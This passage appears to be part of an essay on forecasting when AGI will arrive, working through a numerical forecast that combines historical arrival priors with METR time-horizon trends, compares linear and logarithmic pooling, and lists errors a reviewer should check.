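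Forecasts about benchmarks are easier to check, but the result can mean less. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, was meant to stay hard. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and since then the leading models have clustered in the high 80s. Researchers found that GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. Someone who forecast 86% for 2023 would have been right about the score but could still have misjudged the model's ability.

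### Errors about rates and errors about arrival

Overall, trend extrapolation has predicted rates of progress better than experts have. It was more accurate on energy costs and in Mullins's sample, and extrapolating the recent trend worked best for time horizons. When forecasts of fast-moving technologies were wrong, they usually predicted too little progress, as with solar power, batteries, time horizons, and the computing power and algorithms behind AI. Davidson's model of AI progress originally gave 2040 as the date for AGI, but it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s when its inputs are updated to match what has happened since.

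No method of forecasting when AGI will arrive has a track record worth comparing. Early predictions of AGI were too optimistic, whereas the experts on the Millennium Prize question were too cautious. Arrival priors such as Davidson's are even harder to assess, because they spread their probability over so many years. Suppose two forecasters in 2020 each assume a constant hazard, one with a median of 2035 and the other with a median of 2060. The chance of no AGI by the end of 2026 is 76% for the first and 90% for the second. Six years without AGI therefore favour the second by only 1.2 to 1, although their medians are 25 years apart. By contrast, the time horizons implied by a seven-month doubling and by a faster one differed by a factor of four in less than two years.

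Sarma and colleagues give several reasons why time alone will not fix this. There is no evidence on how much weight to give AI researchers' knowledge of the field relative to superforecasters' forecasting skill. Being well calibrated on next year's benchmark scores does not show that someone will be well calibrated on AGI. Most of the influential models were each built by a single person or team, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce them. The AI Futures Project, for example, moved its forecast for full coding automation later, more because it rebuilt its model than because of new evidence about AI.

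Surveys, prediction markets and models have all shifted towards earlier dates, but their agreement is a weaker signal than the review suggests. All three react to the same product releases, and Sarma and colleagues themselves point out that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they can be wrong together.

Forecasts can also change the outcome they describe. Chip makers planned their research around Moore's law for decades, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies expected to lose if they fell behind the curve. Trend extrapolation may therefore have worked in computing partly because the industry was following a published schedule. AI companies raise money on forecasts of their own progress, which could help sustain a trend while investors believe the forecasts and could end it quickly if investors lose confidence.

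## A worked forecast from start to finish

This section estimates the chance that AGI will exist by the end of 2036, again assuming that no present system qualifies. It combines two estimates from the history of other inventions with one from the trend in AI's own abilities. The word "assumed" marks each number that comes from judgment rather than measurement, so a forecaster who disagrees with one can change it and redo the arithmetic.

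### Step 1: two arrival estimates

The first estimate, 2.6%, comes from counting each calendar year since 1956 as one trial, with a first-trial probability of 1/300. The second, 12%, is based only on the length of the wait so far. Neither takes into account what AI can already do, so the third estimate has to be based on other evidence.

### Step 2: from a time horizon to AGI

GPT-6 Astra had a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026. The assumed threshold is 20,000 hours, or ten working years, the figure one of the AI 2027 forecasters set for a superhuman coder. That is about 500 times as long, or nine doublings.

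In January METR (2026) revised its set of tasks and put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 196 days for the whole period since 2019. The previous tasks had given 165 days for the recent models, so the recent rate depends noticeably on the tasks. At 131 days, the horizon doubles 2.8 times a year and reaches the threshold in early 2030, compared with autumn 2031 at 196 days.

The error range uses the formula for a random walk with drift. It needs a volatility, assumed here to be one doubling a year. AI's own record suggests that this is generous, since growth ran at about 2.2 doublings a year from GPT-4 to o3, 2.9 from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, and 3.0 from there to GPT-6 Astra. With a record of 3.7 years,

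standard error after ten years = 1 · √(10 + 100/3.7) = 6.1 doublings

The central forecast is 28 doublings in ten years, with a 95% range from 16 to 40, and reaching the threshold takes only nine. The same formula puts the crossing between late 2028 and late 2032, with about a one in a thousand chance that it hasn't happened by the end of 2036. An error in the starting point would also matter little, because the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler gives for errors in the human times is only 1.2 doublings, or five months of progress.

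Nearly all the uncertainty is therefore about what reaching the threshold would imply. The forecast assumes a 60% chance that if AI reaches a ten-year horizon on METR's tasks in the early 2030s, it will also be able to do virtually any other cognitive task, at no greater cost than a person, by the end of 2036.

There are good reasons not to go much higher. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Faisal reports much shorter 80%-success horizons for messy work inside AI companies, about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

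Suppose that AGI needs an 80% horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) on messy work. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that Kokotajlo now thinks this level would be enough for coding alone. Going from 16 minutes to 2,000 hours takes 13 doublings, so the horizon would have to double about every nine months to reach that level by the deadline. At METR's slower rate of one doubling every 196 days, it would take seven years. But the slow growth that Naam found in OpenAI's internal horizon suggests a longer wait, and at one doubling a year the horizon would reach that level about three years after the deadline.

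The 60% is the least certain number in the calculation. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to full coding automation, or whether any finite one does. Automating coding is also a much narrower goal than AGI.

### Step 3: a scenario in which progress stalls

The error formula assumes that the trend continues with some noise, so it gives almost no weight to the possibility that the trend ends. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* extrapolates revenue at the leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the present world economy, around the end of 2031. The paper gives this extrapolation some weight but also notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off.

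AI Impacts' records of stalled technologies give a rough rate. Their periods of progress lasted 20 years on average, so progress stopped in about 5% of years. Over the seven years that messy work would need at METR's slower rate, the chance of a stall is

1 − 0.95⁷ = 30%

In the same records, half of the periods of stagnation that ended had lasted 17 years or more, so a stall that began in 2029 would probably continue past 2036. One that began in 2034 might come too late to prevent AGI. The assumed chance of AGI by the end of 2036, given a stall, is 10%.

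The trend estimate combines the two cases:

0.70 · 0.60 + 0.30 · 0.10 = 0.45

### Step 4: pooling the three estimates

The three estimates are now 2.6%, 12% and 45%. There are two standard ways to pool them.

Linear pooling takes the weighted average of the probabilities. Assuming equal weights, the result is (2.6% + 12% + 45%)/3, or about 20%.

For a yes-or-no question, logarithmic pooling takes the weighted average of the logarithms of the odds. The odds, p/(1 − p), are 0.027, 0.136 and 0.818 here. Their logarithms are −3.62, −1.99 and −0.20, which average −1.94. Converting back gives odds of 0.144, or a probability of 13%.

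Linear and logarithmic pooling give similar results when the estimates are close together. With equal weights, 40% and 50% pool to 45% under either method. The results differ more when one estimate is close to zero. With the same weights, 1% and 50% pool to 25.5% under linear pooling and 9% under logarithmic pooling. If one forecaster gives an event no chance, the logarithmic pool is zero no matter how many others disagree, whereas the linear pool still counts the others' estimates at their usual weights.

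Linear pooling suits a forecaster who thinks one of the approaches is right but doesn't know which. Each weight is the probability that the approach is right, and the weighted average follows from the rules of probability. Logarithmic pooling is more natural when several people have judged much the same evidence, each with some error. It also gives the same answer whether they pool before or after updating on a new fact, as long as they all agree on how strongly that fact counts. Linear pooling does this only if the weights change too.

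The three approaches are competing accounts of how AGI arrives, so the rest of the calculation combines their forecasts by linear pooling. The table shows how the result changes with other weights.

| Weight on 2.6% | Weight on 12% | Weight on 45% | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 13% | 7% |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 20% | 13% |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 30% | 22% |
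| 10% | 10% | 80% | 37% | 33% |

In the linear pool, moving ten points of weight from the lowest estimate to the highest raises the forecast by about four points. Switching from a sceptic's weights to an enthusiast's nearly triples the forecast, even though the three estimates stay the same.

### Step 5: updating the weights

A forecaster can set weights by intuition and then update them on evidence. Davidson put a prior over the update rules themselves. His low case gave no weight to the rule that counts computation and 20% to AGI being impossible, twice as much as in his central case. His high case gave 40% to the rule that counts research and 40% to the rule that counts computation. He says he set these weights by intuition. He then raised or lowered each rule's weight according to how probable that rule had made the absence of AGI so far.

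This procedure takes most of the weight away from rules that gave a high chance of early success. Going 71 years without success had a 1.4% chance under Laplace's rule and an 81% chance under the 1/300 rule. If someone in 1956 had split the weight equally between the two, Laplace's share would now be 1.4/(1.4 + 81), or under 2%. The wait-length rule behind the 12% estimate behaves almost the same as Laplace's rule after a long wait, so a forecaster who starts the clock in 1956 should mostly discard it too.

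The same method can score approaches on AI progress from 2021 to 2026. The starting weights must be those a forecaster would have chosen at the end of 2020, again assumed to be a third each. Two facts serve as evidence.

AGI did not arrive in those six years. The chance of that was 364/370, or 98%, under the 1/300 rule and 65/71, or 92%, under the wait-length rule. For the trend approach, a fair comparison is Cotra's 2020 report, which extrapolated computing power to the amount needed to match the training of a human brain. Its median for AGI was 2050, which suggests a small chance of arrival by 2026, so the assumed chance of no AGI by then is 95%.

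The other fact is that AI was completing week-long software tasks by November 2026. The arrival rules don't cover software tasks, so the forecaster has to estimate how likely this ability would be by 2026 if AGI were as remote as each rule implies. The assumed probabilities are 5% for the 1/300 rule and 10% for the wait-length rule. The figure for the trend approach is 20%, because in January 2026 Cotra put her 80th percentile for task length at the end of the year at around 40 hours.

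| Approach | Weight at end of 2020 | Chance of no AGI by 2026 | Chance of week-long tasks by 2026 | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/300 rule | 1/3 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.0164 | 14.9% |
| Wait-length rule | 1/3 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.0305 | 27.7% |
| Trend with a stall | 1/3 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.0633 | 57.4% |

The products add up to 0.1102, and dividing each by that total gives the new weights. The updated forecast is

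0.149 · 2.6% + 0.277 · 12% + 0.574 · 45% = 30%

The absence of AGI barely affects this result, because all three approaches expected it. The result depends almost entirely on the ratio between the chances the approaches assumed for the software tasks. Nobody in 2020 would have given week-long tasks as much as a 20% chance, but dividing all three chances by ten would leave the weights unchanged. If the tasks were equally likely under every approach, the answer would stay at 20%. If the trend approach had given them a 50% chance, the answer would be 37%. Dropping the wait-length rule and giving its starting weight to the 1/300 rule produces 31%.

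Models in this field often give low probability to the data later observed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate from METR's study of Anthropic that AI is now speeding up progress there 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given under a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, which applies Bayes' rule to individual runs of a model. In those runs, the median date for an AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers is February 2027. Because so few runs matched, this forecast depends heavily on the model's most extreme settings, and the team could not establish why the model had given the speed-up such a low probability.

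They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is higher than the 30% reached here for a date nine years later. Most of the gap comes from the arrival estimates, the stall and the 60% link, but some depends on which evidence a forecaster uses. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, an estimate later revised to 75%. However, the 1.7-fold speed-up is five months ahead of the same scenario. A forecaster who updated on only one of these results would conclude that the scenario was too fast or too slow, depending on which one.

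### Faults a reviewer should look for

A reviewer should first check whether the forecaster chose the reference class after seeing the answer. The stall rate above may have this problem, because AI Impacts compiled those records as examples of progress stopping, so 5% a year is probably too high. Halving it would raise the final forecast from 30% to 34%. Thresholds need the same check. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that Kokotajlo cut the horizon needed for coding automation from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the same update he shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Both changes may be right, but if a threshold drops whenever models do well, the same good results bring the forecast date forward twice. A reviewer can ask when the forecaster wrote down the threshold and rerun the forecast with the old one.

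Double counting is harder to spot, because the same evidence can enter under different names. Lifland and colleagues list several simple extrapolations for their superhuman researcher, which mostly point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Much of this agreement comes from METR's study and from figures that Anthropic published about itself, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. The worked forecast uses METR's time horizon twice, for the rate in step 2 and for the weights in step 5. This is legitimate only because the weights depend on what each approach would have predicted beforehand. Scoring the trend approach on how well its curve fits today's horizons would reward it for matching data already used to fit the curve. Adding the Metaculus median as a fourth estimate would also count some evidence twice.

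Reviewers should also check that the rate and its error range come from the same class. Farmer and Lafond's line for older technologies would give AI's time horizon a volatility of about 2.1 doublings a year. Combined with AI's own rate, that would widen the ten-year range from 16–40 doublings to 2–54. None of the technologies behind that line improved nearly as fast as AI, so the wider range only looks cautious. It would be worse to attach the small errors of a steady product such as milk to AI's rate, because a ten-year forecast would then look almost certain.

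The most serious error is to treat the measure as the event, which would move the final forecast more than any other single change considered here. If a ten-year time horizon counted as AGI, the 60% link would become 100%, the trend estimate would rise from 45% to 73%, and the final forecast would rise from 30% to 46%. A 30% link gives a final forecast of 17% and a 90% link gives 42%, so a reviewer with time to question only one number should question the link.
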